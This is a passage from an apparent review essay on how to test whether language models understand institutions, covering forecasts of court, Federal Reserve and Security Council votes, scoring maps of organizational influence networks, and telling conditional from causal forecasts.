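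The models might also have used the profiles to infer each justice's politics. One of the 14 scales runs from conservatism to liberalism. With profiles built slightly differently, removing that scale reduced the average gain above 50% from 11.9 to 10.1 points. But several other scales, such as whether the Constitution's meaning is fixed, also tend to separate conservative justices from liberal ones. A better check would compare the models with a forecaster who knows only which party's president appointed each justice, but Zheng and colleagues use a baseline with no profile.

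To examine the justices' stated reasons, three law-trained annotators placed each opinion on the 14 scales. They agreed with one another 69% of the time, and the best models agreed with them about as often. This is good evidence that models can recognise a legal philosophy in a finished opinion, which is easier than predicting the opinion before the justice writes it.

Predicting a justice's vote is also different from agreeing with it. *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models* (2025) asked 40 models how they would decide Supreme Court cases themselves and compared their answers with the justices' votes. A model with liberal leanings will often agree with liberal justices, even if it cannot predict their reasoning.

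### The Federal Reserve

The Federal Open Market Committee sets American interest rates. Its 12 voting members are seven governors of the Federal Reserve and five presidents of its regional banks. It decides by majority vote eight times a year (*Modeling Hawkish-Dovish Latent Beliefs in Multi-Agent Debate-Based LLMs*, 2025).

In July 2026 the Financial Times compared how well an AI forecasting system, the market and superforecasters had predicted the committee's decisions since November 2024. The newspaper used controls to keep the AI from having access to the outcomes. Good Judgment, an interested party, reports that the AI matched the market, but gives no overall scores.

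The AI's explanations suggest that the result was a tie because the AI drew on market forecasts. For the April 2026 meeting it "relied heavily on market-based trackers", and a week before the September 2025 meeting it named two market sources as its starting point. This resembles the use of market prices on ForecastBench, except that here the system found the prices itself. The newspaper concluded that the AI "does not yet possess the judgment to see where the market errs".

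Good Judgment contrasts this with the superforecasters, who gave a rate cut in September 2025 a 100% chance while the market was in the low 90s and the AI was for a time below 90%. The Fed did cut, but if the market stood at 92%, its Brier score was 0.0064, only slightly worse than the superforecasters' 0. Someone who always rounds 92% up to 100% will also look better than the market until the first time the expected outcome doesn't happen, when their Brier score for that forecast will be 1.

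Good Judgment's *Superforecasters continue to beat the market* cites a longer and more persuasive record, from another Financial Times article, which found superforecasters 30% more accurate on average than futures markets on Fed decisions in 2024 and 2025. If that holds up, it is possible to beat the market on these decisions, though the AI didn't. However, with only eight meetings a year, both comparisons rest on small samples.

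The prediction market Kalshi is a demanding baseline for Fed decisions if a test counts only right and wrong answers. *Kalshi maintains a 'perfect forecast record' in predicting Fed rate decisions* (Angelo, 2026) reports on a working paper which found that the outcome Kalshi's traders favoured matched every Fed decision from 2022 to June 2025. A forecaster could improve on that record only by being confident in the right outcome sooner.

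### Simulated committees

Some researchers have models act out the committee's meeting instead of asking them for a forecast. *FedSight AI* (Hou, Rao and colleagues, 2025) gave GPT-4o agents economic data, regional business reports, the members' published rate projections and the probabilities implied by futures markets. One agent interpreted the market, another proposed three policy options, and three agents playing committee members debated the options and voted.

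The best version of FedSight correctly predicted the Federal Reserve's rate decision at 15 of the 16 meetings in 2023 and 2024 (93.75%). Always predicting no change would have been right at nine of them (56%). FedSight got the direction of the change right every time, compared with 62.5% of the time for an earlier statistical method. Its average error implies that its one wrong prediction was off by a quarter of a percentage point.

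This is a weak test of forecasting, for two reasons. First, GPT-4o's training data run to October 2023, so they cover six of the 16 meetings, including all four rate rises. Hou and colleagues argue that the agents reason from the supplied data instead of recalling the answer, but they can't rule out recall on those six meetings. Recall is a real risk. Tan, Parmar and colleagues (2026), in *LEAF*, found that models predicting stock-market trends did 147% better on average on dates before their training cutoffs than on later ones. Second, the system saw market odds, and Kalshi's favourite was right at all 16 meetings. The Kalshi prices may have been more recent than FedSight's data, which were from two days before each meeting, so that comparison isn't exact.

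FedSight tests knowledge of individual members even less. Its three simulated members are types, such as "Regional Pragmatists", which the researchers derived by clustering past participants. Its "agent accuracy", which reached 90%, compares each simulated vote with the committee's decision. If the real committee votes 10–2 and one simulated member dissents, that dissent counts as an error, even though two real members also dissented.

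*MiniFed* (Seok, Wen and colleagues, 2024) had earlier used agents to represent the committee's real members. Hou and colleagues put its accuracy at 75% on the 2018 meetings. FedSight predicted all of those meetings correctly, but GPT-4o's training data would include their outcomes too.

*Faux Fed, Real Stakes*, from George Washington University, describes a simulation of the Federal Open Market Committee by the economists Tara Sinclair and Sophia Kazinnik. They ran it hours before the committee's July 2025 meeting, so the model could not have memorized the outcome. They created personas of the actual members, gave them the latest economic data and told them about the political pressure for rate cuts. The simulated committee kept rates unchanged, as the real one did, with some dissent. This is a better design for studying members, but one meeting is very little evidence. Telling the personas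 about the political pressure may also have produced the dissent, so it is important to check whether the simulated dissenters were the same people as the real ones.

### Legislatures and the Security Council

In a legislature, the baseline to beat is a forecast that everyone votes with their party. Suppose a party with 52 of 100 seats supports a bill and the other party opposes it, but three members of the larger party rebel and the bill fails 49–51. The baseline gets 97% of the votes right but the outcome wrong. A high score on individual votes is therefore unimpressive in a disciplined legislature unless the model also identifies the rebels.

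*Political Actor Agent* (2024) gives a language model a profile of a legislator that includes 20 past votes, and has it predict whether the legislator will support, oppose or abstain on a later bill. The method seems most useful when there is little past data, as with new legislators. *Persona-driven Simulation of Voting Behavior in the European Parliament* (2025) likewise has models take on the personas of politicians. But 20 votes are usually enough to reveal a legislator's party, so these methods need testing on votes where members broke with their party.

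The Security Council has no parties to predict votes from, but its members almost always vote in favour. *Benchmarking LLMs for Political Science* (Liang, Yang and colleagues, 2025) collects draft resolutions from 1994 to 2024. It tests whether a model that reads a draft can predict how a given country voted and, separately, whether the Council adopted the draft, which takes at least nine votes in favour and no veto.

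Of the 17,430 votes, 17,020 were in favour and only 16 were against, so always answering "in favour" would be right 98% of the time. Liang and colleagues therefore use balanced accuracy, which gives equal weight to votes in favour, votes against and abstentions. Always answering "in favour" scores only 0.33 on this measure. The best model, GPT-4o, scored 0.82, so it was often right about countries that voted against or abstained.

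That score depends heavily on a handful of votes. The test set appears to contain about half of the 16 votes against, and each of those eight would change balanced accuracy by four percentage points. Sixteen votes against are also far too few to account for the 98 drafts that the Council didn't adopt, so the voting data probably omit most of the vetoes. GPT-4o's training data may also cover nearly all of these decisions.

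GPT-4o's balanced accuracy in predicting adoption was 0.68. Always predicting adoption would be right 95% of the time and should give a balanced accuracy of 0.5, but two older text classifiers that seem to have done this scored 0.33. The calculation may have included a third category by mistake, so it is hard to say how good 0.68 is.

In another of the benchmark's tasks, models are told how every country voted and then write the speech in which one country explains its vote. Qwen2.5-7B, a small model, tied for first place with a score of 0.623 for similarity in meaning to the real speech, just ahead of GPT-4o's 0.619. It was well behind at predicting votes, with a score of 0.70, so the two tasks appear to require different skills.

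Few other tests of this kind exist for diplomacy. Pozniak and Sania (2026), in *The Foreign Policy AI Evaluation Gap*, screened almost 80,000 records of research on AI and related fields and found only 12 relevant papers. They warn that multiple-choice questions can be misleading measures of diplomatic judgement, but accept their use for narrower tasks. Predicting a Security Council vote is such a task, because the countries settle most of the draft's wording in private before they vote.

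### Contested decisions

Knowledge of an institution should matter most for decisions that can't be predicted from party, precedent or the market. No study here shows a language model beating all three baselines on such decisions. The AI in the Fed test only matched the market. The models that predicted Supreme Court justices' votes beat a 50% baseline on split decisions, but they had probably memorized the rulings, and the study didn't compare them with predictions based on the justices' party ties. GPT-4o did far better on Security Council votes than a baseline that always predicts support, but it had probably memorized the results too, and very few of the votes were against.

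A better test would pick out contested decisions in advance. Zheng and colleagues used cases that had produced a dissent, but a forecaster wouldn't know beforehand which cases those would be. An evaluator could instead choose Fed meetings for which no outcome had a market probability above 75% a week earlier, or court cases where the justices' past votes suggested a 5–4 split, and then score the model on the few members whose votes were in doubt.

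If a baseline correctly predicts about 50% of the doubtful votes and a model about 60%, an evaluator needs roughly 200 independent votes for an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the 5% significance level. Votes in the same case aren't independent, because misreading the case can make several predictions wrong. The Supreme Court decides only 70 to 90 cases a year, and many aren't close, so collecting enough votes could take most of a decade. Pooling votes from many courts, committees and city councils would be faster, and it would also test whether a model can learn the habits of much less famous institutions.

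## Mapping an organization: who decides and who depends on whom

Courts and legislatures usually publish their members' votes, but few organizations publish whose advice their staff follow or who can quietly stop a project. To test whether a model knows these things, an evaluator has to ask it to map who has this influence in an organization, and then find out who actually does.

### Scoring a map

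Mathematically, an organizational map is a graph. Its nodes are people or units, and its edges are directed links of several types, such as *reports to*, *seeks advice from*, *can veto* and *controls the budget of*. Each edge represents a specific claim, such as (Tom, reports to, Omar). Reversing the names or changing the link type changes the claim.

Let M be the set of edges in a model's map and T the set of edges in the true map. Two fractions compare them:

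precision = |M ∩ T| / |M|

recall = |M ∩ T| / |T|

Precision is the share of the model's edges that exist, and recall is the share of the real edges that the model found. An evaluator needs both, because a model can get perfect precision by drawing only one obvious edge, or perfect recall by connecting everybody to everybody.

Suppose the planning office in the invented city has five people. Ruth is the director, Omar and Lena are planners, Tom is an assistant and Iris is the records clerk. On the official chart, Omar, Lena and Iris report to Ruth, and Tom reports to Omar. But Iris has worked there for 30 years and remembers why every unsuccessful application failed, so Ruth, Omar and Lena ask her for advice. Omar and Tom also ask Lena.

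A model reads the city's website and copies the chart correctly. It then guesses that Omar and Lena seek advice from Ruth, and that Tom seeks advice from Omar and Lena. Of these four advice edges, only the one from Tom to Lena is right.

| Type of edge | Real | Drawn | Correct | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reports to | 4 | 4 | 4 | 100% | 100% |
| Seeks advice from | 5 | 4 | 1 | 25% | 20% |
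| Both together | 9 | 8 | 5 | 63% | 56% |

The combined score looks passable, but the model has missed all three edges that lead to Iris, the person the director relies on. The formal chart and the working network therefore need separate scores. The chart is often on a website, and a model can copy it without learning how the office works. An evaluator could use the chart as a baseline for the advice network by assuming that everyone consults their boss. In this office, that baseline gets none of the five advice edges right.

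Plain accuracy would be a poor substitute for precision and recall. Five people form 20 ordered pairs, of which only five are advice ties here, so a blank map gets the other 15 right and scores 75%. But precision and recall count every edge equally. Missing the one official who can veto a project lowers a model's score no more than missing a minor official, so it makes sense to report veto edges separately.

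### How well people map their own workplaces

Reporting lines are on record, but usually the only way to learn who seeks advice from whom is to ask, and the two people involved may disagree. Yenigün, Ertan and Siciliano (2016), in *Omission and Commission Errors in Network Cognition and Network Estimation*, count a tie only if both people report it. Landis, Kilduff and colleagues (2018), in *The Paradox of Agency*, count it if the person who seeks the advice reports it. If Omar says he consults Lena and Lena doesn't recall it, only the second rule counts the tie, so a model's score will depend partly on which rule is used.

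Yenigün and colleagues compared the true networks of five workplaces with what their members believed about who was tied to whom. Depending on the workplace, the average member identified 28 to 46% of the real ties and wrongly reported a tie in 3 to 14% of the cases where none existed.

Precision could also be low, because fewer than a fifth of the possible ties existed in any of these workplaces. At a small firm with the pseudonym Silicon Systems, the average employee identified 36% of the real ties and wrongly reported 14% of the absent ones. At those rates, only about 40% of the reported ties would have been real even if a fifth of all possible ties had existed.

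People also differed in how readily they reported a tie. Those who reported few false ties tended to miss many real ones (the two error rates correlated at −0.68 to −0.94). Ranking people by precision alone would favour those who report few ties, and ranking them by recall would favour those who think everyone is connected.

### Accurate maps and power

The best-known evidence that such maps matter also comes from Silicon Systems. In a study published in 1990, the organizational researcher David Krackhardt surveyed the firm, which had 36 employees and sold, installed and maintained information systems. Employees named the people they would go to for help or advice and the people they considered friends. They also said whom each of their colleagues would name. Krackhardt compared each employee's view of the network with the actual network and asked employees to rate their colleagues' power.

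Employees who saw the advice network more accurately had a reputation for being more powerful. Krackhardt argued that an accurate picture of the network is a source of power, in addition to formal rank and a central position in it. He found no such relationship for accuracy about the friendship network.

The difference may arise because advice ties show who depends on whom to get work done, while friends may have little influence over each other's work. But the lack of a detected correlation for friendship could also be due to the small sample. With 36 people, a study would miss a true correlation of 0.3 more than half the time.

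Kilduff and Krackhardt (2008), in *Effects of Network Accuracy on Individuals' Perceived Power*, explain that a list of the most powerful people isn't enough to anticipate who will support or resist a proposal, because it doesn't show whether those people act together, which groups they represent or whom each can influence. For example, two city councils could have equally powerful directors, one of whom influences four members of the majority and the other only members who are always outvoted.

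The 1990 study can't establish that a good map makes people powerful. Powerful employees may have better maps because colleagues bring them information, or long tenure at a firm may give employees both influence and knowledge of its network.

Experimental evidence makes it less likely that power itself improves people's maps. Landis and colleagues studied whether people notice gaps in their network, meaning pairs of contacts who don't consult each other. These gaps are useful because someone who connects the pair can control what passes between them. Among 162 employees of a marketing and media agency, those who felt more powerful saw fewer gaps, even after the researchers accounted for the actual number. In an experiment, the researchers then made some participants feel powerful and had them learn the ties among hypothetical future colleagues. These participants tended to see fewer gaps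 than there were.

If feeling powerful makes people's maps worse, it can't explain why Krackhardt's powerful employees had better ones. But holding a high position may have a different effect. At the marketing agency, employees of higher formal rank saw more gaps. Marineau (2012), in *Individuals’ Formal Power and Their Social Network Accuracy*, likewise found that people with more formal power at a call centre were more accurate about some kinds of relationship, particularly negative personal ones. Perhaps managers hear about conflicts because they have to settle them.

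Negative ties may be especially hard for other people to see. In a presentation from the University of Kentucky (2013), 39 people's views of their workplace had average accuracy scores of 0.18 for who trusted whom on work tasks, 0.14 for friendship and 0.04 for dislike. A model working from an organization's documents would probably have the same difficulty, since people rarely write down whom they dislike.

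A better test of cause and effect would give an accurate map to randomly chosen employees and check whether they became more influential than the rest. Even a positive result might not apply to an AI model with the same map, because employees already have colleagues, a job and a reputation, and the model might have none of these.

### Inferring rank from Enron's email

Computer scientists tried to infer organizational structure from messages long before current language models existed. They usually used the email archive of Enron, an American energy company that collapsed in 2001 and whose messages became public during the fraud investigation. *Communication network dynamics in a large organizational hierarchy* (Josephs, Peng and Crawford, 2022) lists studies from 2004 onwards that tried to classify employees by rank. Many relied on patterns of communication, such as how many emails a person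 sent and received.

To score such methods, researchers need to know the real hierarchy. *Dialog Structure Through the Lens of Gender, Gender Environment, and Power* (2017) describes the most detailed version of Enron's hierarchy, which other researchers had extracted from the company's organizational charts. It covers 1,518 employees and 2,155 direct links between a superior and a subordinate. The total rises to 13,724 with indirect links, such as the one between Ruth and her planner's assistant Tom.

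Many researchers set an easier task than drawing the organization chart. *Author Commitment and Social Power* (2018) tries to identify the superior in pairs of people who appear in the same email thread. The pairs come from the list of 13,724 links, so the two people in each pair are already known to be in the same chain of command. Random guessing would get about half of the pairs right. Even a perfect score wouldn't show who reports directly to whom, because only 16% of the links on the list are direct.

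*Detecting Hierarchical Ties Using Link-Analysis Ranking at Different Levels of Time Granularity* (2017) comes closer to scoring a map of an organization, because it tests predictions of who manages whom. The predictions are based on how many emails each of 155 employees sent to each of the others every week, and are checked for the 146 employees whose direct manager is known. Picking one of the other 154 people at random would identify the right manager less than 1% of the time.

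All of these methods try to recover the formal hierarchy, but the most central people in a company's email traffic can differ from those at the top of its hierarchy. *Network Analysis with the Enron Email Corpus* (2014) ranked employees on several measures of centrality, and only two of the main executives made the top ten on any of them. Kenneth Lay, the chairman and chief executive, came fourth on how often a person lies on the shortest path between two others, and the president, Greg Whalley, came eighth on closeness to everyone else. On a measure that rewards links to well-connected people, most of the top ten were lawyers.

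This fails to reconstruct the chart, but it could be quite an accurate picture of the working network, since a company in legal trouble may well depend on its lawyers. Nobody can tell without a survey of whom Enron's employees actually consulted.

Nobody ever officially confirmed the Enron hierarchy, as *Combining Machine Learning and Social Network Analysis to Reveal the Organizational Structures* (2019) notes. That study merges seven ranks into three and assumes that the structure stayed the same for more than three years. Enron is also a poor test for today's language models, whose training data probably includes much of the archive and the research about it.

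### Language models that draw networks

Researchers can describe a set of fictional people to a language model and have it decide who is friends with whom. *LLMs generate structurally realistic social networks but overestimate political homophily* (2024) compared networks made this way with real ones. The generated networks had a realistic structure, but two of the generation methods consistently produced too much political homophily, the tendency of people to form ties with others who share their politics. This held for several measures and for comparisons with both online and offline networks.

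On a map of a political body, the same error would leave out some of the cross-party alliances, which are the most likely to decide a close vote. Suppose a council has ten working alliances, six within parties and four across them. A model that shows nine within parties and one across them must miss at least three of the four cross-party alliances.

Because the people are fictional, this kind of test scores a network's overall statistics rather than its individual ties. A model mapping a real office could get the number of ties and the amount of clustering right but connect the wrong people.

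*Can AI Guess What You Know?* (2026) comes closest to testing models on a real organization. It gave seven language models 27,188 Slack messages that 43 people had written over about seven and a half years. The models identified the skills that came up in each person's messages and estimated how much that person knew about them. Then 27 of the people rated their own knowledge from 0 to 100.

The best model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, was off by 21 points on average, and the worst by 33. These errors are large, since answering 50 every time would be off by 25 points on average if the self-ratings were spread evenly over the scale. The ratings probably weren't spread that evenly, so without a simple baseline it is hard to say how much even the best model inferred. Once a person had written a certain minimum number of messages, having more didn't reliably reduce the error. The models tested are no longer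 the strongest available.

The self-ratings are also an imperfect standard, because a modest expert may rate herself below a confident beginner. The study scores what each person knows but not who depends on whom. A model could correctly infer that Iris knows the most about old planning applications without discovering that the director asks her about them.

### Simulated companies

Researchers who build a simulated company know its entire structure. They could score an agent's map of that structure exactly, but they often score something else.

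In *Leveraging Large Language Models for Tacit Knowledge Discovery in Organizational Contexts* (2025), an agent has to collect undocumented knowledge about a company's database tables. Normally, a person has to find the right specialist first, which can take a long time in a large company. Across 864 simulations with different organizational structures, the agent acquired complete knowledge of the tables 94.9% of the time.

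This score measures task success, and an agent may do well on it without a good map of the organization. It could eventually find the right person by asking one employee after another and following up every referral, and still be unable to say who depends on whom. Real employees might also ignore its questions or withhold knowledge that makes them hard to replace.

Other benchmarks test whether an agent understands a company's software. Many companies keep their records and approvals on the ServiceNow platform, where a change to one record can automatically trigger changes to others. For example, when an agent transfers an employee to another department, one hidden rule might remove her right to approve purchases, and another might send her pending approvals to a manager who is on leave.

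*World of Workflows* (2026) tests agents in a ServiceNow environment with more than 4,000 such rules and 55 active workflows. Its 234 tasks test whether agents can complete work without breaking constraints and whether they can model how the system behaves. Leading models consistently failed to foresee the side effects of their own actions, and so broke constraints without noticing. Predicting these effects is still different from mapping the whole organization.

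In *Continual Enterprise World Model Discovery in Dynamic Systems* (2026), the agent has to write down the rules of a simulated company. The benchmark, EnterpriseWorldShift, has nine linked tables and starts with 25 hidden rules, organized into four chains in which one rule activates the next. The agent can read the records, change one and watch what happens. It has to work out the rules from these experiments and keep its account correct as the researchers change the rules over four versions of the company. The researchers wrote every rule, so the correct answers are known, and they evaluate the agents on 600 test actions.

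Of these benchmarks, this one comes closest to testing mapping, but it covers software. A ServiceNow rule does the same thing every time its conditions are met, while a planning director may make an exception for a developer she trusts. The method of investigation would also be hard to use in an organization. An agent can change a database record twenty times to see what follows, but staff would soon notice someone who kept submitting odd requests to find out who objected.

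### Why nobody has scored a map of a real organization

No published test appears to have asked a frontier model to map a real organization's working network and then scored each link in the map. The people best placed to run such a test usually work inside the organization, which has good reasons to keep its messages private. Enron's email archive became public only because of a criminal scandal.

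Access to the messages wouldn't be enough, because many informal ties leave no record. Ruth may walk over to Iris's desk to ask for advice. Vetoes are even harder to observe, because the most effective ones are never used. If Ruth knows that the water utility would refuse to certify a project, she may advise the developer not to apply, and the files will contain no refusal.

Surveys can fill in some of this, but Yenigün and colleagues cite an average response rate of just over 50% in organizational research. If a random half of the staff respond, both people in a tie will have answered for only about a quarter of the ties. Researchers can partly make up for this by using what respondents say about other people's ties. In one illustration, Yenigün and colleagues sampled 10 of 21 managers. Accepting any tie with at least one report recovered an estimated 92% of the real ties, but it also counted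 30% of the absent ones as real. Requiring three reports reduced these figures to 58% and 8%. An evaluator who treated such an estimate as the true map would sometimes mark a model's correct answers wrong.

Networks also change quickly. Ertan, Siciliano and Yenigün (2019), in *Perception accuracy, biases and path dependency in longitudinal social networks*, followed 26 students who began a business degree as strangers. Between September and December, 83 friendship ties survived, 66 ended and 78 new ones formed. By December, a perfect map from September would have had 56% precision and 52% recall. Ties in an established office probably change more slowly, but a model that relies on old documents will have the same problem.

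The students didn't keep up well either. Their average accuracy was 0.37 in the third week and 0.43 in the second semester, on a scale where 1 is a perfect match, and the difference wasn't statistically significant. Most of their later errors came from failing to update an earlier belief. They tracked their own standing better, and the vast majority could tell whether they were becoming more or less popular.

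Researchers could test this directly with a willing organization. They would survey its staff and save a copy of its documents in the same week, so that the documents and the survey answers describe the same network. A model would read the documents and draw a separate map for each type of tie. The researchers could compare its advice map with one that assumes everyone consults their boss, and with maps drawn by employees. The employees' maps may not be very hard to beat. If the organization resembled the five workplaces that Yenigün and colleagues examined, a model that found half of the real ties and reported no more false ones than employees do would map the network more accurately than the average employee.

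## Conditional and causal forecasts: what would happen if something changed

A model may accurately map the invented planning office, including the director's reliance on Iris, the records clerk, yet be unable to predict what would happen if Iris retired. That prediction would be a causal forecast, and it is easy to mistake an ordinary conditional forecast for one.

### One election, three probabilities

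In an invented country with an election this autumn, forecasters want to know the chance of a recession next year. The economy may already be weakening when people vote. If it is, voters are more likely to choose the opposition, and a recession is also more likely. The election result itself has no effect on the economy. In 1,000 such elections, the results would be:

| Economy at the election | Winner | Elections | Recessions the next year |
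|---|---|---|---|
| Weakening | Opposition | 320 | 192 |
| Weakening | Government | 80 | 48 |
| Healthy | Opposition | 180 | 18 |
| Healthy | Government | 420 | 42 |

Let Y be a recession and X an opposition victory. The plain forecast, P(Y), is 300 out of 1,000, or 30%.

The *conditional forecast*, P(Y | X), is the chance of a recession given that the opposition wins the election. The opposition wins 500 elections, and a recession follows 210 of them, so P(Y | X) is 42%. The same calculation for government victories gives 18%.

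The *interventional forecast*, P(Y | do(X)), is the chance of a recession if somebody put the opposition in office regardless of how people voted. The economy would still be weakening in 40% of cases, where the risk of recession is 60%, and healthy in the other 60%, where the risk is 10%. The forecast is therefore 0.4 × 60% + 0.6 × 10% = 30%. It is also 30% if somebody kept the government in office.

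Both conditional forecasts are right. But a voter who takes the gap between 42% and 18% as the effect of the opposition's policies, and votes for the government to avoid a recession, gains nothing. The state of the economy is a *confounder*, a common cause of the two events. If u stands for that state, the two quantities differ only in how they weight it:

P(Y | X) = Σ P(Y | X, u) × P(u | X)

P(Y | do(X)) = Σ P(Y | X, u) × P(u)

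The economy is weakening in 64% of the elections that the opposition wins but in only 40% of all elections.

Confounding can even reverse the sign of the apparent effect. Suppose the opposition's policies cut the risk of recession by five percentage points in either kind of economy. Putting the opposition in office would then lower the overall risk from 30% to 25%, but recessions would still follow 37% of its victories and only 18% of the government's.

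Scoring doesn't expose the mistake. In the original example, a forecaster who gives 42% if the opposition wins and 18% if the government wins has an expected Brier score of 0.196. One who correctly works out that the winner makes no difference, and gives 30% in both cases, has a worse expected score of 0.21. The first forecaster deserves the better score because the election result is evidence about the economy, but the score doesn't test causal knowledge.

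FutureSearch's *Introducing Decision Forecasts* describes how a staff member asked Claude Opus 5 how likely an AI-caused event was to do more than $1 billion in damage. Opus gave 62% if US legislators paused the training of frontier models before the end of 2026, and 8% if they didn't. It put the chance of a pause at 1.5% and explained that legislators would only act that quickly after a severe shock, which would also cause the damage. The two forecasts therefore don't imply that a pause itself would make such an event nearly eight times as likely.

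### Only one history

A benchmark can score a conditional forecast only if the condition comes true. If the opposition wins, the organizer can score the 42% forecast but not the 18% one. Prediction markets have the same problem and refund bets when the condition isn't met, which Astral Codex Ten gives as one reason they have been slow to offer such questions. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (2025), which concerns forecasts that influence the events they predict, also separates correctness for observed conditions from correctness for counterfactual ones. If Opus was right to give its condition a 1.5% chance, its 62% conditional forecast will probably never be scored.

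The interventional forecast is harder still to check, because even if the opposition wins and a recession follows, nobody can rerun the year with the government in office. For large groups, researchers get around this by deciding at random who receives what, as in the survey experiments whose results GPT-4 predicted. They can't do this for a particular national election, which happens only once and whose winner isn't assigned at random.

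Researchers at the Forecasting Research Institute suggested to Astral Codex Ten that a forecaster could partly solve this problem by building a causal forecast from many conditional ones, asking separately about each combination of background circumstances. Ten yes-or-no circumstances make 2¹⁰ = 1,024 combinations, which is too many for people to work through but manageable for an AI system. This is the second formula above with a more detailed u. At least one company tries something similar, though no study has measured how well it works.

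The method needs a list of circumstances that includes every important common cause and leaves out anything the election itself changes. Suppose an opposition win would harm the economy by frightening businesses. A forecaster who compared only worlds with equal business confidence after the election would miss that harm.

Labels in this field are a poor guide to what a test measures. *SocietyBench* (2026) has models forecast "counterfactual" social worlds, which are real events with the names replaced and the dates shifted so that models can't recognize them. This guards against leakage but doesn't test interventions, because the causes stay the same. *Building Social World Models with Large Language Models* (2026) presents a simulator of market reactions to hypothetical events as an interventional "what-if" engine. It also warns that the contrast it measures is conditional, which is the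 more accurate description.

### How well models handle a condition

Astral Codex Ten reports that the Forecasting Research Institute tested models on conditional questions in about late 2025 and found that they did significantly worse than on ordinary ones. The models seemed not to fully understand what a conditional question was. The institute doesn't appear to have published the test, so the size of the drop, the models and the wording of the questions are unknown. The result is also about a year old.

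The experts whom Astral Codex Ten consulted thought AI was still worse at conditional forecasts than the best superforecasters, and wouldn't guess how it compared with an average smart person. They expected models to improve gradually rather than suddenly. A new benchmark should give a better measure of models' ability within months. FutureSearch, Preseen and Mantic already offer conditional forecasts to customers.

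The closest published evidence is the paired questions in the original ForecastBench. Karger and colleagues included them because some events are closely related, such as a US stock market record and a US recession, while others are not, such as the same record and Spain winning the World Cup. The models gave joint probabilities, so their conditional forecasts can be calculated as P(Y | X) = P(X and Y) / P(X).

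Models trailed the derived human baseline on these questions, but they dated from 2024. Giving four joint probabilities also leaves more room for arithmetic errors than giving one conditional probability. The result is consistent with the institute's later finding but can't replace it.

The purpose of a question may matter too. *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026) gave four models the same statistical relationship in two settings, one calling for academic scrutiny and the other for practical recommendations. Over 480 trials, the models were less careful to separate correlation from causation in the practical setting, which is where someone looking for a way to change an outcome would normally ask.

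### Consistency checks

A tester can find some errors before the outcome is known, because a forecaster's probabilities have to be consistent with one another. If the opposition has a 50% chance of winning, and the chance of a recession if the opposition wins is 42%, then the chance of both must be 50% × 42% = 21%. If a model gives those first two probabilities but puts the chance of both at 30%, at least one of its three forecasts is wrong.

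*Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (2024) measures such a violation by how much an imaginary bettor could win from it with certainty. In a simplified version, the model's probabilities are prices for tickets that pay $1. The bettor sells a ticket on both a recession and an opposition victory for 30 cents. He buys a recession ticket for 42 cents, refunded if the opposition loses, and 0.42 of a ticket on an opposition victory for 21 cents.

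| Outcome | Ticket on both | Recession ticket | Victory tickets | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opposition wins, recession | −70¢ | +58¢ | +21¢ | +9¢ |
| Opposition wins, no recession | +30¢ | −42¢ | +21¢ | +9¢ |
| Opposition loses | +30¢ | 0 | −21¢ | +9¢ |

He wins 9 cents whatever happens, and 9 percentage points is exactly how far the model's 30% is from the correct 21%.

Fairly recent systems still make simpler mistakes. *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts* (Yuan, Alur and colleagues, 2026) describes an invented forecaster who gives a candidate a 40% chance of winning by at least 1% of the vote but a 50% chance of winning by at least 5%. The researchers then tested a GPT-5.1 forecaster with web search, asking it each related question separately. Its probabilities for an event and its opposite should have added up to 100%, but the typical miss was about 22 percentage points (a mean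 squared error of 0.047). For sets of several mutually exclusive outcomes, the typical miss was about 47 points.

Yuan and colleagues trained a small model to reconcile the forecasts using the reasoning behind each one. This cut the violations by 82 to 90% and improved the Brier score from 0.152 to 0.138. But consistency alone doesn't make forecasts accurate. In their comparison, a language model without this training removed all the violations but made the Brier score 4% worse. Their checks cover only opposites, mutually exclusive outcomes and nested events such as the two winning margins, so they don't test conditional probabilities.

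Consistency checks don't test causal knowledge either. The figures 50%, 42% and 21% are consistent even if the person reading them thinks that the opposition causes recessions. The conditional check could still catch a model that gives the causal answer, 30%, when asked for the conditional one, because 50% × 30% is 15%, not 21%. A tester could ask for both quantities and check that only the conditional answer fits the joint probability.

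### Saved games as second histories

*ForecastBench-Sim* (Lee, Merrill and Karger, 2026) uses Freeciv, an open-source strategy game in the style of *Civilization*. Computer-controlled civilizations found cities, develop technology, trade and fight wars. An evaluator can save the game, change one thing, play on, and compare the result with the same period in the unchanged game.

The forecaster receives a report on the world at turn 60. The report contains maps, a list of important events, and tables of each civilization's current and past government, treasury, technologies and cities. In one of the 11 worlds, a civilization called the Komi has about 19 cities, while two of its four rivals hold no territory.

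There are 4,655 yes-or-no questions and 2,310 numerical ones, covering seven horizons 30 turns apart, from turn 90 to turn 270. One yes-or-no question is whether the Komi will have more than 25 cities at turn 240. The matching numerical question is how many they will have, and the forecaster answers with five points of a probability distribution.

The nine models that Lee and colleagues examine most closely could read the reports, with Brier scores below 0.032 on yes-or-no questions about turn 60 itself. They were much worse at forecasting, averaging 0.205 at 30 turns ahead and 0.264 at 210 turns, the longest horizon. Always answering 50% would have earned a better score of 0.25 at that horizon.

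Sudden shocks are probably part of the reason. The companion paper *Is Capability a Liability?* (2026) explains that models can do well in these games by extending real trends but fail when they are too confident that the trends will last. At the two longest horizons, about half of the treasuries ended up below the models' 10th-percentile forecasts.

The design covers all three quantities in the election example. The answer to an ordinary question is P(Y). Researchers could estimate P(Y | X) by comparing many games in which an event happened naturally with games in which it didn't, but the released benchmark doesn't yet include a set of games for this. To estimate P(Y | do(X)), the researchers edit a saved game and continue it from there.

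### Two edits and a placebo

Lee and colleagues piloted two edits. One switched a civilization's government to a republic, and the other added 500 gold to its treasury. That is a large sum, since the Komi had 261 gold at turn 60 and the richest civilization in their world had 455.

A model first forecasts without knowing about the edit, then again after learning of it. The *intervention gain* measures how much closer the second forecast is to what happened in the edited game. The appendix defines it in words. As a difference in Brier scores, it would be:

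gain = (first forecast − outcome in edited game)² − (second forecast − outcome in edited game)²

Suppose a model gives the Komi a 40% chance of passing 25 cities, then raises this to 55% when told that they become a republic. If they do pass 25 in the edited game, the squared error falls from 0.36 to 0.2025, a gain of about 0.16.

Learning about the change made all nine models' forecasts somewhat more accurate on average in both pilots. The average gain ranged from 0.029 to 0.057 for the republic and from 0.013 to 0.062 for the gold.

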